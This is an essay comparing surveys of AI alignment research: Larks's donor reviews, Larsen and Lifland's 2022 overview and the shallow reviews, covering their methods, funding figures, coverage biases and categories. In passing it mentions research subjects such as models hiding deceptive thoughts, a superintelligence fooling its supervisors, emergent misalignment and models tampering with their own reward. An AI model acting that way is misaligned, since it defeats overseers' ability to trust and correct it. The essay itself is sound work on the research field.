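# Surveys of AI alignment research: their uses and criticisms

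## What the main surveys cover and how they were made

AI alignment research is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the aims their makers and users intend, and to notice when they do not. It draws on machine learning, mathematics and some philosophy, and much of it developed outside universities. Results may appear in conference papers, in posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum (linked discussion sites where much of the early work appeared), on company blogs, or in shared documents that only a few colleagues open. Even published work can be hard to recognise as alignment research. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues wrote a paper on imitation learning that bears on mesa-optimisers, meaning trained models that pursue goals of their own. Their forum post explained the connection, but the paper never used the word, so a newcomer searching the academic literature for "mesa-optimisers" would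 have missed it.

A field survey is meant to list and describe most of the current work in a research field. Alignment has three main examples: the annual reviews that an author called Larks wrote from 2016 to 2021, an overview that Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote in 2022, and the "shallow reviews" that Gavin Leech has led since 2023. The 2022 overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, lists six earlier overviews, including Larks's, but several of those only compare a handful of proposals or set out one researcher's view of the problem.

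### Larks's reviews for donors

Larks wrote the reviews for potential donors. They appeared on LessWrong and on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Larks compared the reviewer's role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for investors. The reviews go organisation by organisation because donors have to choose whom to fund.

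The 2021 edition covers December 2020 to November 2021. A typical entry gives the organisation's location and founders, then discusses its papers from that year, and ends with its finances so that readers can compare output with budget. According to its entry, GovAI, an Oxford group that studies AI governance, had about $3.5 million in cash, which it expected to last two to three years. The Future of Humanity Institute, also in Oxford, had no figures to share because its university had banned it from fundraising.

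Larks also critiqued the papers. For example, a post by Andrew Critch described futures in which competition between AI companies ends in human extinction. Larks replied that, according to standard economics, the perfect competition assumed in Critch's story is good for consumers, and that firms under that much pressure could not afford the fortified compounds they have in the story. Neither of the later surveys systematically critiques individual papers.

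Larks covered small organisations more completely than large ones. If an organisation had only one report, Larks reviewed it, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley produced so much that Larks picked out what looked most interesting. Larks listed papers with authors from several organisations under the first author's organisation. For readers who cared more about a topic than an organisation, Larks labelled the papers with 21 "un-scientifically-chosen" hashtags that could be searched for within the page.

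### Thomas and Eli's overview

Thomas and Eli wanted to explain who was doing what in technical alignment and why, because they thought no good source did so. Thomas wrote about 85% of the survey, mostly while taking part in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. They reported spending about 75 hours on it, which averages roughly three hours for each of the 24 approaches in their summary table.

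For each approach, the table gives the problem it addresses, its current method and its scale. The rows are an odd mixture, with DeepMind, which has 20 to 25 people on its alignment teams, listed alongside one person's summer project and several university labs. The main text describes most approaches and then gives an opinion, often explaining the motivation in between.

The entry on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, describes a proposal involving two models. The predictor forecasts the state of the world and acts on its forecasts, and ARC wants to train the reporter to tell humans what the predictor believes. But training on human-labelled examples can reward the reporter for saying what a human would think is true instead. According to Thomas, the motivation is that a working reporter could expose deceptive thoughts during training, so developers could correct the model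 or stop. Thomas was unsure that a solution exists even in theory, and worried that training against the reporter would push the system towards whatever the reporter fails to catch, but still ranked the idea among the most promising in the field.

The two authors, Thomas and Eli, give numbers for some of their opinions, and they sometimes differ. Thomas put the chance that deep learning will scale to artificial general intelligence at about 95%, and Eli put it above 80%. Both used their estimates as a reason to doubt CHAI's best-known proposal, which they thought would help mainly if deep learning did not scale that far.

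Thomas and Eli warned that parts of their survey were not very reliable. The people they described had not endorsed the descriptions, the length of an entry reflected how much they happened to know, and they included only a few academics. They were counting on Cunningham's Law, the adage that the quickest way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. This worked at least twice, when Thomas revised the entries on the Center for AI Safety and the Center on Long-Term Risk after comments from Thomas Woodside and Jesse Clifton.

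### The shallow reviews

Gavin Leech, who posts as technicalities, published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* with a co-author called Stag in November 2023. Gavin complained that existing maps of the field were mostly too old to be a guide, and that there was no common knowledge of which projects people had abandoned or renamed. The review was meant as an index where someone who had heard about an exciting idea at a conference could look up what became of it, or roughly how many people were working on it. Gavin contrasted it with Larks's reviews, since directing donations was not its main aim.

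Gavin first planned to cover only alignment, but widened the scope to technical safety because a strict definition of alignment would have excluded most of the work, including tests of what models can do. Later editions kept the wider scope and left out policy and governance.

These reviews take as their unit the research agenda, a line of work joined by a shared aim, method or group of people, often spanning several papers and organisations. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* web page (2025) acknowledges that agendas vary greatly in how much anyone directs them. Anthropic's work on circuits, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, is a coherent programme with recognisable leaders, whereas "iterative alignment", the reviewers' name for adjusting models by optimising their outputs, has hundreds of people and no leader. *Shallow review of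 technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) had already called the agenda "an odd unit", partly because it leaves out exploratory research that has no manifesto yet.

The entry on emergent misalignment in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) contains every standard field:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Summary | Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave in general |
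| Theory of change (the steps by which the work is supposed to have its effect) | Predict, detect and prevent that spread; find and strengthen the model's internal representation of good behaviour |
| General approach | Behaviourist science: study what goes in and what comes out |
| Target case | Pessimistic |
| Orthodox alignment problems | Goals misgeneralise outside the training distribution; a superintelligence can fool human supervisors |
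| See also | Auditing real models; pragmatic interpretability |
| Some names | The organisation Truthful AI; Jan Betley, Owain Evans and seven others |
| Critiques | Two links |
| Funded by | Coefficient Giving, more than $1 million |
| Estimated full-time equivalents (FTEs) | 10–50 |
| Some outputs | 17 links |

Several of these fields are the reviewers' own guesses. The target case, which they took from the researcher Richard Ngo, records how hard an agenda assumes alignment will be. "Pessimistic" is the middle setting, between an optimistic case in which models' written reasoning can be trusted and a worst case in which power-seeking and hidden deception are widespread. The orthodox problems come from a list of 13 by David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts the agendas by these problems. It lists 29 that bear on goals that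 misgeneralise, and none that bear on the problem that a plan for averting catastrophe may be too complex for humans to understand. The 2023 review also guessed the companies' theory of change for iterative alignment, because Gavin had never seen them state one.

The search grew far more systematic over the three editions. The 2023 edition included any agenda that Gavin had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. Entries drew on public documents and, where possible, private correspondence, and Gavin expected more than ten errors. Each entry also had a line for scoring the project on five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, such as whether it could keep secrets. Gavin left the scores blank to remind readers how little people in the field know about each other.

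In 2024 the team grew to five named authors, who spent about an hour on each entry. They started from the previous year's list, dropped Yudkowsky's criteria, and added the target cases and orthodox problems. To find people who do not post on the forums, they searched conferences and arXiv, where most machine-learning papers first appear. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100 by karma (readers' votes) and novelty. The final decision was still informal; as technicalities and colleagues wrote, "The inclusion criterion is vibes", meaning whether something seemed relevant to them.

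For 2025 the reviewers doubled the time they spent on each entry, to about two hours, and turned the search into nearly a pipeline. They collected all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, and all LessWrong posts filed under AI. They added four other people's link collections, conference pages and a year of Twitter. A language model then discarded irrelevant links and sorted the rest into agendas. The model missed things in systematic ways, so the team loosened the filter, then went through what remained by hand and reclassified it. They also had a model try to redraw the taxonomy, the review's set of categories, but were not impressed. Ten friends read the draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

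Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety reports a raw scrape of over 2,000 links, of which about 700 were included. The same page mentions more than 3,000 scraped links and 3,300 candidates, presumably counted at different stages. Between a fifth and a third of the links were kept, depending on the starting figure. The finished review has about 800 links, probably because some were added by hand.

The reviews included about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimated that the field was growing by around 20% a year, so most of the last increase must come from more thorough searching, and the totals are not a reliable measure of the field's growth.

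The shallow reviews do not rank research agendas and mostly avoid judging them. The 2024 review says "We don't comment on quality", and the critiques field leaves evaluation to other people. Some opinions still appear. The 2025 entry on emergent misalignment mentions "a stream of exciting work", and the section on Chinese companies opens by saying that they often don't attempt to be safe.

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a 2026 edition, but one may still come, since the last two came out on 29 December 2024 and 17 December 2025. There doesn't seem to be a live version either, although one of the 2025 authors told a reader they were "thinking of making it real-time rather than annual". The 2025 edition has a browsable website, a spreadsheet and a public repository with its data and code, all of which describe the field up to November 2025. *More AI safety research and project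 ideas I haven't seen* (2026) asks for a regularly updated database showing how many people work on each proposed intervention. The closest existing resource may be the database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which catalogues papers but not the people or agendas behind them.

### The three compared

Whether a survey groups papers by organization or by research topic affects what a reader learns from it. In 2021 researchers at CHAI published a method for finding clusters of closely connected neurons in a network. Larks listed the paper under CHAI, explained what it did and tagged it as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Thomas and Eli also listed it under CHAI, as other work that Thomas liked. A shallow review would list such a paper with interpretability work from other groups. That arrangement is more useful to someone choosing a research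 topic than to someone deciding whether to fund CHAI.

| | Larks, 2016–2021 | Thomas and Eli, 2022 | Shallow reviews, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help donors choose between organisations | Explain who is doing what in technical alignment, and why | Let people look up current work; help new researchers get their bearings |
| Unit | Organisation, then individual paper | Approach: a company, lab, person or project | Research agenda |
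| Sources | Published research, plus what organisations shared about staff and money | Published work and conversations with researchers | 2023: public documents and private correspondence; 2024: public information, with arXiv, conference and forum searches; 2025: the same on a much larger scale, with a language model as first filter |
| Time spent | Spare time around a job | About 75 hours in total | About one hour per entry in 2024, two in 2025 |
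| Passes judgement? | Yes, on papers and organisations | Yes, an opinion on each approach | Officially no; links to critiques by others |

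## Using a survey to give money, enter the field or trace its history

### Giving money

Only Larks's reviews include a method for choosing where to donate. In the 2021 edition, Larks judged what each organisation had produced that year and compared it with the budget, which gives a rough idea of how much good research each dollar had paid for. This is an average over past spending, and an organisation can do excellent work on its existing budget but not need more, so Larks also looked at how soon each one would run out of money.

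Larks estimated this runway by dividing an organisation's cash and pledged funding by its planned budget for the following year. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which provides engineers, assistants and other support to university research groups, had about $2.4 million and planned to spend $2.0 million in 2022. AI Safety Support, which coached people early in their research careers, had less money than it planned to spend.

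| | Cash and pledges | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Runway (Larks's method) | Runway at 2021 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERI | $2.4m | $2.3m | $2.0m | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |
| AI Safety Support | $0.44m | $0.17m | $0.65m | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |

Going by Larks's figures, AI Safety Support needed money sooner than BERI. But it was planning to grow nearly fourfold, and at its existing size its reserves would have lasted much longer than BERI's. A short runway can mean that an organisation is in trouble or that it has big plans, and a donor should find out which before treating the need as urgent. Larks called the calculation "very naïve" and the results only suggestive.

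Larks was sceptical of charities that sought donations to build up much more than 18 months of reserves. Some reserves make sense, since charities are expensive to set up and close, and one could otherwise fail just because a donor lost interest. But money held in reserve could fund useful work now, at that charity or another, and future donors can pay for future work. Larks also worried that an organisation with years of funding no longer has to convince anyone that its work is worthwhile.

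Judging organisations by past output favours older ones. Larks thought this was right for donors who don't know the people involved, because new organisations should get their first money from people who know them well and approach other donors once they have results, much as start-ups raise money privately before they sell shares to the public. The method works less well for groups that keep their research secret for safety reasons, because a donor can't tell valuable secret work from no work.

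In 2021 Larks also asked each organisation which other organisation it would be most excited to see funded. The most common answer by far was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gives grants to individual safety researchers and small projects, followed by a general wish that the money go to something underfunded. The question was clever because researchers know things about each other's work that outsiders can't learn from papers. But Larks gave no vote counts, some organisations declined to answer, and people tend to name groups they already know. Some respondents may also have hoped for LTFF grants themselves, although Larks thought their expected share of any extra money was too small for this to matter much.

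Larks gave to the LTFF too. The 2021 edition gives the decision in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that readers could make up their own minds first. Larks wrote that many of the groups doing the best research were companies or already had enough money for their plans, while others disclosed too little to be evaluated. Larks wanted the LTFF to have enough money for skilled researchers to make a career out of its grants. BERI would probably have been the second choice. Because of conflicts of interest, Larks declined to call any of this a recommendation.

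After reviewing the papers, Larks gave to a fund, the LTFF, that would choose grants on Larks's behalf. Larks had also reviewed the fund, and estimated that 85% of the roughly $4.96 million it granted in 2021 went to things Larks would have funded. Any donor can run the same check on a fund that publishes its grants. The LTFF was bad at publishing them, and its running total of payouts was about eight months and 55 grants out of date.

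### Do small donors still need a review?

In 2022 Larks announced that there would be no review that year. One of the reasons was that large funders had left small donors with little to gain from one. The main examples were Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the foundation set up with profits from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As Larks saw it, a small donor could give to:

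- **A large organisation that the large funders support.** They will probably give less to make up for the donation, so it hardly matters which of these organisations the donor picks.
- **A large organisation that the large funders have rejected.** The donor is betting against professional evaluators, and there is a high chance that the donor is wrong.
- **A small organisation that the large funders have not heard of.** Larks had probably not heard of it either, so the review would be no help.

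The point about well-supported organisations is strong if the large funders adjust their grants. But a small donation does add to the total if a funder has already fixed the amount or will pay only part of a budget. Rejected organisations are a harder case. Larks had said the year before that Open Philanthropy was so dominant that nearly everyone able to evaluate it independently had taken its money or might want to. An apparent consensus against an organisation may therefore be mostly one funder's opinion. FTX, one of the two funders Larks had named, also went bankrupt that November.

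Small organisations have become easier to find since then. The shallow reviews draw on a much wider search than one person with a day job could do, and they list projects with only one or two people. A donor would still have to find out whether those people need money.

Some readers thought the reviews were still worth writing. One replied to Larks that the aim should now be to change the minds of the large funders. Another thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever because people were making more decisions about more work, though Larks's time had become more valuable too. The first reply is appealing because changing even one decision by a large funder could matter more than persuading many small donors. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $68.5 million on AI in the year before the 2021 review.

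But large funders have their own evaluators, who can ask applicants for information that is not public, so it is less clear that a review based mainly on published papers would tell them much. When Gavin Leech applied for money to produce the 2024 shallow review, Open Philanthropy planned to contribute $5,000. Its employee Matt Putz called the overview a valuable reference, "especially for newcomers", and did not mention using it to choose grants.

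The shallow reviews try to show funders which work has already received money. Many entries in the 2024 edition name the funders and give the total publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. This works well for small groups. For example, Simplex, which studies what structures a model must track to predict the future, had received $74,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But for tests of what models can do, the reviewers could only write "Tens of millions?", and they had no figure for Google DeepMind.

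As technicalities and colleagues admitted, showing funders how much money an area has received "proves to be hard". Companies rarely announce what they spend on a particular line of safety research, and grants often go to an organisation that works on several. In the 2023 edition, the same $5.3 million for the whole of Redwood Research appears under two of its agendas, so anyone adding up the column would count it twice. Some other funding entries were wrong. Funders will probably find the lists of names more useful, because they can see whom to ask. In 2023, Gavin advised donors to consider places like the LTFF, where specialists would choose for them at no charge.

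### Entering the field

Leech also told potential funders that the 2023 review was "a standard intro resource at 80k", meaning 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. People applying for money have an obvious reason to say such things, but 80,000 Hours' own lists partly confirm the claim. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) has 67 resources, chosen to highlight what the organisation's advisers most commonly recommend, and the shallow review is second under "Overviews". *Technical AI safety upskilling resources*, another version of the list, also includes the review and names the 2024 edition's five authors. The advisers have therefore recommended it since at least 2025, though being one of 67 resources is a slightly weaker endorsement than "standard" suggests.

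People have also recommended the shallow review to individual newcomers. In *AMA*, a careers thread on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2025, a computer science undergraduate asked how much mathematics, machine learning and programming they would need for safety research. One commenter "highly" recommended the review, both as an overview and as a way to find agendas that would excite the student and suit their skills. The commenter had also made a list of upskilling resources, apparently the 80,000 Hours one, so the recommendation may not be independent. Three comments in the thread link to the 2024 edition, as does a comment in a May 2025 LessWrong thread where someone asked for career advice.

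The other evidence comes mostly from comments under the reviews. Someone from MATS, the mentoring programme that Thomas attended, called the 2023 list great for planning its summer 2024 programme. Another reader had been away from alignment for six months and found the list useful for setting up a new research agenda. In reply to Larks's 2022 announcement on LessWrong, one person said they had never cared about where to donate and used Larks's reviews to catch up on research they had missed. They told beginners to read a dozen interesting papers from each year's edition.

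Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who helped pay for the 2024 update, wrote in a comment on Leech's application that such a list helps newcomers mostly by putting all the areas worth considering in one place, with key links. He thought the author's views on which areas matter most would add less, unless the author has excellent taste.

None of this shows that a survey helps people choose better projects. People who comment under a review are more likely than most to have found it useful, and no one seems to have tracked what newcomers did next. But looking up the options before choosing one is sensible, and the surveys make that much quicker.

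A newcomer shouldn't read any of them from start to finish. Larks advised against it, and the 2025 reviewers admitted that theirs was too long to read. This order should work better:

1. Start with an introduction to the problem itself, such as a course from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety online. The surveys say little about why alignment might be difficult.
2. Skim the one-sentence summaries in the latest shallow review and pick a handful of agendas that sound interesting.
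3. Read the full entries for those, then at least one paper and one critique for each. The theory of change is the most important field, because it shows what would have to go right for the work to matter.
4. Look up the same ideas in Thomas and Eli's overview. It is from 2022 and many of the details are out of date, but it explains the motivation for an approach, and the authors' doubts about it, at much greater length.
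5. Check what the people named in the entry have published since November 2025, where the latest review ends.
6. Try a small project on evenings or weekends, as the reply in *AMA* suggested, and show it to someone who works on the agenda.

The number of people working on an agenda is a poor guide to whether a newcomer should join it. In 2023 Gavin guessed that enough people were probably already trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, but called this work an excellent way into the field because it had so many ready-made projects. It might suit someone who wants to learn the skills, even if the field does not need another specialist.

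### Tracing the field's history

The shallow reviews are useful to historians partly because they list work that has stopped. Research groups like to announce new projects but often end old ones without saying so. Larks noticed that organisations were also far more willing to mention staff who had joined than staff who had left.

In the 2024 edition, technicalities and colleagues moved agendas from the previous year to a list of agendas without outputs if they had produced nothing public, and to a "graveyard" if the reviewers knew that the work had stopped. The graveyard includes Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It also includes the agent foundations work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had tried to develop a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. The reviewers noted that some of that institute's researchers were continuing elsewhere.

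An entry on either list may mislead readers about what happened to the idea. In 2023 the reviewers described an Anthropic agenda called externalised reasoning oversight, in which a model writes out its reasoning in plain English so people can check it for signs of danger. A year later it was on the list of agendas without outputs. But the 2025 edition lists 17 outputs for chain-of-thought monitoring, which supervises models' written reasoning for much the same purpose. A historian who followed only the original name would miss this later work and think the idea had been abandoned.

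People sometimes disagree about whether a project has ended. The 2024 graveyard lists "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had set out to build an automated alignment researcher. A reader asked whether the team was gone too, since its leaders had left and news reports described it as dissolved. One response was that OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing relevant work with some of the same people. They could both be right, since a team can end while its research continues. Agendas can also be left out by accident. Steve Byrnes's work on the brain's social instincts as a possible model for AI was in the 2023 edition but not the original 2024 one, although he was still pursuing it. The reviewers added it after he pointed this out.

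It is tempting to line up the editions and treat them as a time series, especially where they give numbers. The estimates for training models by optimising their outputs show why this doesn't work:

| Edition | Name of the agenda | Estimated FTEs | Who the reviewers had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Prosaic alignment / alignment by default | About 1,000 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Scale, Hugging Face and others |
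| 2024 | Iterative alignment | Over 1,000 | Post-training teams at most labs |
| 2025 | Iterative alignment, now divided into work during and after pretraining | Over 500 "in some sense" | Post-training teams at most labs |

The estimates of "over 1,000" people in 2024 and "over 500" in 2025 are both minimums, so the workforce could have stayed at 1,500. It may not have halved, and the reviewers thought that the field as a whole was growing. The boundaries of the agenda also changed. In 2024 its outputs included deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI uses to train models to reason about written safety rules, but the 2025 reviewers mention that method under a separate agenda for model specifications and constitutions.

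Figures for a single organisation are easier to compare because its boundaries change less. The estimate for FAR, a research group that works on making AI systems robust, went from 10 people in 2023 to 25 in 2024, which probably reflects growth. But even comparisons of a single organisation often fail. The estimate for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, went from 14 to "10-50". Larks's reviews are a better source on money. Many entries in the 2021 edition give an organisation's spending for two years and its budget for the next, so a historian can compare the plan with what happened.

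The growing length of the reviews causes a similar problem. According to technicalities and colleagues, one commenter thought they shouldn't write the review at all, because its length fools people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. They disagreed, but warned readers that the review was an exercise in quantity and that "activity is not the same as progress".

That reply concedes most of the commenter's point. A warning at the top doesn't help someone who follows a link to a single entry or only hears how many papers the review contains. Comparing the counts across editions is especially misleading, because the jump in 2025 came mostly from more thorough searching.

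Readers who look at the entries themselves should be less likely to be misled, because the entries don't suggest that the field was close to solving the problems on the list. For the agenda with more than 1,000 people in 2024, the reviewers named no orthodox alignment problem that it could help with, and wrote that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing". For tests of models' capabilities, with over 100 people, they answered "none; a barometer for risk".

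Neither side offered evidence of what readers conclude. At least one reader of the 2024 edition had heeded the warning. They suggested charting changes to the list over time as "progress", and explained that they used quotation marks because more people working doesn't necessarily lead to more useful results. The reviewers chose not to put judgements of quality next to the links, and the objection is a good argument for doing so. But it is a weak argument against having a list, because people who can't find out what others have tried are even less able to judge how much progress there has been.

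## Checking a survey's coverage, categories and judgements

### Coverage

Surveys of alignment research tend to cover work from LessWrong and effective altruism better than work from universities and ordinary companies. This coverage bias starts with whom the authors know. For example, John Wentworth was mentoring Thomas while Thomas worked on the 2022 overview. The entry on Wentworth's research, which occupied about two people, is several times as long as the entry on Sam Bowman's lab at New York University, whose research Thomas admits to not understanding very well. Thomas and Eli also warned that they were "not very familiar with most of the academic alignment work being done".

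A survey can also miss relevant work that isn't labelled as alignment. In 2023 Gavin did not look for work by "academics who don't frame their work as alignment". Searching the forums makes this worse, since the 2024 reviewers selected Alignment Forum posts partly by the votes of the forum's own readers. No survey can do much about research that companies keep private.

Surveys can miss even well-known work. Larks's 2020 and 2021 reviews both left out infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of how an agent can reason about a world too complex for it to model exactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had listed it among its most interesting public work of 2020. When a reader asked why it was missing, Larks agreed that it seemed to be affiliated with MIRI and mentioned possibly adding it. A year later, Thomas called infra-Bayesianism by far the most promising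 direction if alignment requires a formal understanding of AI systems.

The later shallow reviews fixed part of the problem. In 2024, technicalities and colleagues searched arXiv and conferences, but warned that they had still missed things, particularly "academic work which is unindexed and hard to discover". The 2025 search was much broader and included the word "steerability" because some academics use it instead of "alignment". University researchers now have a good chance of being included even if they don't know the reviewers or post on LessWrong.

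But the search still favoured the forums. A post became a candidate just by appearing on the Alignment Forum, whereas an arXiv paper had to contain one of the search phrases or come from a researcher on the reviewers' list. A paper that used only the term "adversarial robustness" could easily have failed both tests. The reviewers could add search terms, but then they would have more irrelevant papers to remove. Their search for "alignment" had already brought in papers about indexing sequences.

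Searching for papers also favours ideas that are ready to be written up. Arb Research tried to include early work that is hard to explain, but wrote that "in general we fail".

Readers of these surveys have trouble noticing the gaps because most of them found the survey on the same forums. One reader of the 2024 edition commented that it had left out almost nothing, and also asked the reviewers to add the reader's own project.

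A survey built by a completely different method is a better test. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, on 1 November 2023. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and include a term connected with a stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383, about 14% of the total.

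Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then sorted the papers by the risk each addresses. The largest of their eight groups deals with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that do badly because some training labels are wrong. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contains much of what people on the Alignment Forum would consider the core of the subject, such as whether an AI system would let people correct it or would tamper with its own reward. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering, and that people shouldn't associate it mainly with existential risk.

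The shallow reviews give a very different picture. In 2025, Arb Research matched 26 agendas with the problem that a superintelligence can fool its human supervisors, and 24 with the problem that human values are hard to specify. Only goal misgeneralisation was matched with more. Someone who read only one of the two surveys would get a lopsided idea of what safety researchers do.

Coverage bias explains only part of this difference. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge a bias of their own. They left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, so they were bound to find less about superintelligence. They also used a broader definition than the shallow reviews, which cover work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects. A paper on mislabelled data wouldn't qualify for those reviews even if the reviewers had found it. A fairer test would compare only the topics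 that both surveys include, such as interpretability and unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a trained model). This would require repeating the database search, which ended a year before the period that the 2025 review covers.

Readers can do a small version of this test by searching the survey for a few papers that ought to be in it, preferably by people who never post on LessWrong. If most are missing, the survey is probably a poor guide to that topic. One missing paper means little, and the 2025 reviewers said that an omission isn't strong evidence that a paper or researcher is irrelevant.

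Surveys leave some topics out deliberately. Gavin left out governance in 2023 because it gets attention anyway, and admitted that this also excluded some good technical work, such as ways of monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. The 2024 reviewers thought the omission mattered even more that year because, for example, MIRI had become a policy organisation and most of its new work was outside their scope. The 2025 edition also leaves out misuse, security and AI rights.

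These exclusions are reasonable, since the reviews are already too long to read and the reviewers say what they left out. But a reader may mistake a gap in the survey for a gap in the field. After reading about the organisations in Larks's 2021 review, one person concluded that there was far too little research on government policy. That inference was fair because Larks covered policy, but it would be unsound if drawn from a shallow review, which leaves policy out.

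### Categories

A survey that sorts research into a tree has to decide which feature of a project matters most. If it groups projects by method, it may separate projects that share a purpose, and vice versa. In 2023 Gavin put each piece of work in a single cluster and added "see also" notes where clusters overlapped. A year later, technicalities and colleagues noticed that a lot of the "juiciest" work was under "miscellaneous", "suggesting that our taxonomy isn't right, or that tree data structures aren't".

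The 2025 reviewers kept the tree but let people and papers appear in several places. They also replaced the main division between understanding models and controlling them with one between black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which deals with its internals.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) shows how hard this is to apply. The researchers looked for directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The paper reports that developers can use these directions to detect personality changes while a model is in use, prevent or reverse unwanted changes from training, and flag the training data that would cause them.

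The 2025 review lists the paper under *Character training and persona steering*, in the black-box half of the tree, but the method depends entirely on looking inside the model. The reviewers even labelled that agenda's general approach "cognitive", their term for work that tries to understand a model's algorithms.

Another taxonomy, which a postdoc at CHAI posted in 2025, has no category for a model's character at all. Going by the definitions in each taxonomy, the parts of the project would fit best in these places:

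| What the researchers did | 2025 shallow review | CHAI postdoc's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Found directions that correspond to traits | Monitoring concepts (white-box) | Behavioural analysis and probing |
| Tracked personality changes during use | Monitoring concepts (white-box) | Runtime monitoring |
| Steered the model away from a trait | Activation engineering (white-box) | Model editing and unlearning |
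| Prevented unwanted changes during fine-tuning | Character training and persona steering (black-box) | Fine-tuning and adaptation safety |
| Flagged harmful training data | Data filtering (black-box) | Data management |

None of these placements is wrong. The shallow review's choice helps readers interested in the personalities of language models, but those who browse only the white-box half for new interpretability work could miss the paper.

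The same page lists *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which Miles Wang and colleagues studied the causes of emergent misalignment. Elsewhere, the review has separate entries for that topic and for each of the paper's main techniques, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning and breaking its activations into simpler features. Searching the whole review for a title or author is therefore safer than relying on one branch. The number of papers in a branch depends as much on how the review files them as on how much research exists.

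Researchers sometimes dispute how a survey classifies their work. Commenting on the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, one objected that Gavin had put work on "catastrophic Goodhart" under the wrong project. That work concerns what goes wrong when a system optimises an imperfect measure, and the researcher said it was about understanding optimisation. In 2024 the researcher behind "Altair agent foundations" asked the reviewers to change the entry's target case from worst-case to pessimistic, and to remove one of the orthodox problems. The work was meant to clarify most of these problems, not solve them. An entry field for the problems an agenda could solve doesn't suit that kind of research very well.

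Reviewers can instead sort the same work in more than one way. When Arb Research arranged the 2025 agendas by orthodox problem, the counts added up to 128 for about 70 agendas, so the average agenda appeared nearly twice. A commenter on the 2023 review preferred a grid, with one axis for what the work is about, from a single AI system up to a whole society, and the other for when it applies, from design through training and use to the longer-term effects on society. A grid makes gaps visible as empty squares, whereas a tree that reviewers build from existing work includes only categories that someone is already working in. The commenter thought some of the empty squares were badly neglected.

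### Judgements

Larks criticised individual papers, and Thomas and Eli signed their opinions. The shallow reviewers avoid commenting on quality, but they still have to choose which critiques to link to. In 2024 a reader called Satron asked them to remove Adam Gleave's criticism of guaranteed safe AI, an approach that aims to prove that a system's outputs meet a formal safety specification. Satron complained that Gleave gave no reasons. The reviewers kept the link because Gleave was an active contributor, and added the complaint in a footnote.

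This was a sensible compromise, but it shows that a linked critique isn't necessarily a good one. An agenda with no linked critique may also be unsound. Arb Research found that technical critiques were somewhat rare, and thought its own coverage of them was probably very poor. It searched partly through links between LessWrong posts, so agendas that aren't discussed on LessWrong are likely to look less controversial than they are.

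Explicit opinions are easier to check because a reader can see what they depend on. Thomas expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about ten years, and therefore gave mathematical theories like infra-Bayesianism less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, but would have been much more optimistic with more time. Eli, whose median estimate was 25 to 30 years, was more positive about slow, indirect work, such as research on how to do alignment research. Readers can adjust both opinions to fit their own timelines.

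#### Eli's estimate for Ought

Eli's judgement of Ought is the easiest to take apart because Eli gave a number for every step. Ought made an AI research assistant called Elicit. It wanted developers to supervise the process by which an AI system reaches an answer instead of rewarding the system for good outcomes, since a system that is rewarded for outcomes may learn to produce things that only look good. Eli thought this would prevent a catastrophe only if all of the following were true:

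- Process-based systems can compete with systems that developers train end to end (10%).
- They are also enough safer to make the difference between catastrophe and survival (3%).
- Ought builds AGI, or strongly influences the organisation that does (1%).

Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold, so Eli could multiply them:

$$0.10 \times 0.03 \times 0.01 = 0.00003 = 0.003\%$$

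The result is very sensitive to the guesses:

| Guesses | Result |
|---|---|
| Eli's own (10%, 3%, 1%) | 0.003% |
| Process-based systems more likely to compete (50%, 3%, 1%) | 0.015% |
| Larger safety advantage more likely (10%, 30%, 1%) | 0.03% |
| Ought more likely to have influence (10%, 3%, 10%) | 0.03% |
| All of these changes (50%, 30%, 10%) | 1.5% |

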